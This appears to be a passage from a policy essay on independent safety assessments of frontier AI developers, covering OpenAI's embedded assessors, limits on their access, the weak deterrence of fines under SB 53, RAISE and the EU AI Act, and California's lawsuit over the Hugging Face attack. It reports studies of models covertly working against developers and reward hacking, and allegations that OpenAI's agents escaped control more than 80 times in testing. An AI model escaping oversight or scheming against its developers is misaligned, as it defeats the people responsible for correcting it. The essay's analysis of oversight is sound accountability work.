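In September, Sam Altman matched Amodei's promise, pledging that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors, each with a separate task.

Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would catch them. It will publish two reports. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans another test of the company's monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce staff review how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task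 is scored).

Goodfire, by contrast, will use tools for analysing models' internal activity to help OpenAI debug its training runs, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The work may make models safer, but it isn't much of a check on OpenAI's leaders.

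OpenAI's terms for outside assessors are tighter than METR's terms at Anthropic. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold data just because they are unfavourable. METR can set its own priorities within its chosen run, though OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, added that OpenAI often approves the members of an assessor's team.

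| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for the company's own risk assessors | Agreed models and records, which differ for each assessor |
| Funding | Unpaid for its recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenAI supplies Apollo's tools and computing |
| Who chooses the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as with a colleague | Apollo may speak to approved staff and suggest others |
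| Publication | No company veto, and METR can dispute redactions publicly | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Researchers quickly objected that this was not what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quoted Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October. He called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly.

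OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors are getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. That may be true, and someone with a model's training records can learn things they couldn't learn from talking to staff. But an employee doesn't need permission to talk to a colleague, so "employee-like access" doesn't describe these terms. Mowshowitz welcomed the program and its choice of assessors but reached the same conclusion about the pledge.

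OpenAI linked the program to the White House accord, as ITPro reported, and the program may well satisfy the accord's weaker promise. This is only a first phase, and the program should be judged on whether the second phase removes the restrictions unrelated to security.

One restriction is on when assessors can publish. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessments, published in September, give the developer time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but less so for a finding that a model is too dangerous to release, because the developer could launch the model before the report comes out. A fixed deadline, with no extension for a launch, would solve most of this problem.

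### What a clean review is worth

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) examined a more routine outside check, in which a reviewer assesses whether a company follows its own safety framework. The review does not assess whether the framework is strong enough, so a company can pass even if its framework is too weak. The reviewer might be an accounting firm, an evaluation group such as METR, or both.

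Homewood and colleagues expect such reviews to increase compliance, partly because research in other fields has found that employees perform better when they expect an audit. They also warn that a review could give inaccurate results and create a false sense of security.

How much a clean result should reassure people depends on how good the reviewer is at finding problems, which a published certificate may not show. Suppose one company in ten is breaching its framework, and the reviewer wrongly accuses 5 per cent of the compliant ones. If the reviewer catches 70 per cent of the real breaches, a company that passes has about a 3 per cent chance of being in breach. If the reviewer catches only 20 per cent, the chance is almost 9 per cent, only slightly below the 10 per cent before the review.

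A reviewer who sees only policies and organisation charts will probably be closer to the second case. Under the most minimal approach that Homewood and colleagues describe, the reviewer examines only such documents and the company announces only that a review took place. Their most comprehensive approach adds operational and technical evidence, and the company publishes a summary report.

Reviewers have a harder time catching breaches when employees censor themselves. Staff may tell an outsider things they haven't told senior management, but they may say less if they think management is listening. Some arrangements under discussion in October could have made that worse, including a proposal to have company employees observe the embedded teams at work.

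Apollo's agreement has a similar problem. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A tester who knows about a missing run would therefore have to reveal herself to the company before she could explain what she saw. This raises *r*, her chance of being punished in the earlier inequality. Anyone who had watched three colleagues lose their jobs after a dispute partly about contact with METR would probably not approach Apollo.

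Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This makes some sense because employees can be wrong. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. An evaluator can protect its sources better by interviewing everyone on a team, or a random selection, because being interviewed then doesn't suggest that someone raised a concern. Random investigations protect informants for the same reason. Interviewing each member of a 25-person safety team for half an hour would take two days.

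Developers have real reasons to be cautious about outside reviewers. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Their suggested remedies include logging every file a reviewer opens and keeping sensitive documents in a secure room. A company can do both without choosing whom the reviewer talks to.

### Fines that fall on the company

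If an outside evaluator finds that a developer lied, the consequences depend on the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, explains that under the law, companies design their own safety practices and government bodies can check their claims. SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). It requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require developers to use them.

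| Rule | Relevant misconduct | Largest fine | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or breaking the company's own safety framework | $1 million per violation | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | False statements and failures to disclose | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The developer |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Breaking the act's duties, or giving regulators misleading information | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | The company that provides the model |
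| White House accord | Breaking a voluntary pledge to use outside auditors or evaluators | None | Nobody |

Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. At that rate, a company takes in $1 million every eight minutes. A two-week launch delay that cut its revenue by 1 per cent during those weeks would cost it $25 million. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter executives from hiding a reason to delay, even if they were certain to pay it.

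The European maximum is much higher. Three per cent of $65 billion is almost $2 billion. But the act uses turnover from the previous financial year, so if a company's revenue had since tripled, the maximum would be only 1 per cent of its current revenue.

Small fines can still help when company leaders want the truth. In the earlier inspection game, a company that bore $250,000 of the harm from each hidden violation inspected so little that 20 per cent of reports contained one. If the law added a $1 million fine and outsiders had a 30 per cent chance of discovering each violation, the company's expected loss per violation would rise to $550,000. It would then inspect enough that only about 9 per cent of reports contained a violation.

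None of these fines applies to an employee who hides or invents a result. SB 53 also exempts statements a company made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. If a tester invents a score and her employer publishes it believing it to be true, the company may not be liable either. The tester still risks losing her job and her unvested shares, but only if her employer wants to punish her.

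Other laws can apply to individuals. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a US federal agency is a crime that carries up to five years in prison. When a company sells shares to the public, investors can sue its directors and the executives who signed the registration statement over material falsehoods in it. But a tester's misleading safety report to her own manager would probably fall outside both laws unless it was part of a larger deception of the government or investors.

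Lawmakers have also considered rewarding developers for submitting to outside checks. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and that certified developers get some protection against injury lawsuits. Such schemes risk repeating Gujarat's experience. If a certificate is valuable and developers can choose who issues it, the most lenient certifier will attract the most customers.

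### California's case against OpenAI

The most important attempt at enforcement so far began on 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its assessors, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. He accused it of having "misled and endangered the public" by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, both much older than any rule about AI, rather than on SB 53's fines.

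Part of the case concerns misreporting. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, after assuring the public that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). If a court agrees that such assurances can be unlawful, a company could be sued for breaking a safety promise that has no penalty attached, such as the White House accord.

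OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI developer had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack. No court has ruled on the allegations.

California wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, IBTimes UK reports in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, would owe $400,000 in total.

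The total could be much larger if the court counted each person OpenAI misled as a separate violation. In a 1973 case about false claims by encyclopaedia sellers, California's Supreme Court counted violations by the number of people who had received them. A million misled users would mean a maximum of $2.5 billion for each defendant. The state would first have to prove that OpenAI's statements were misleading, and judges have wide discretion over the amount.

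The other remedies may matter more to OpenAI than the penalties. Bonta wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order it to change how it develops and tests models. A court order could require outside checks without letting OpenAI set their terms or end them when a contract ran out.

The lawsuit could also force OpenAI to hand over internal emails about who knew of the monitoring problems and who decided to continue. Besides the two OpenAI organisations, the complaint lists 100 unnamed defendants, a standard practice in California that lets the state add people or companies later. So far the state hasn't named any individual executive or employee.
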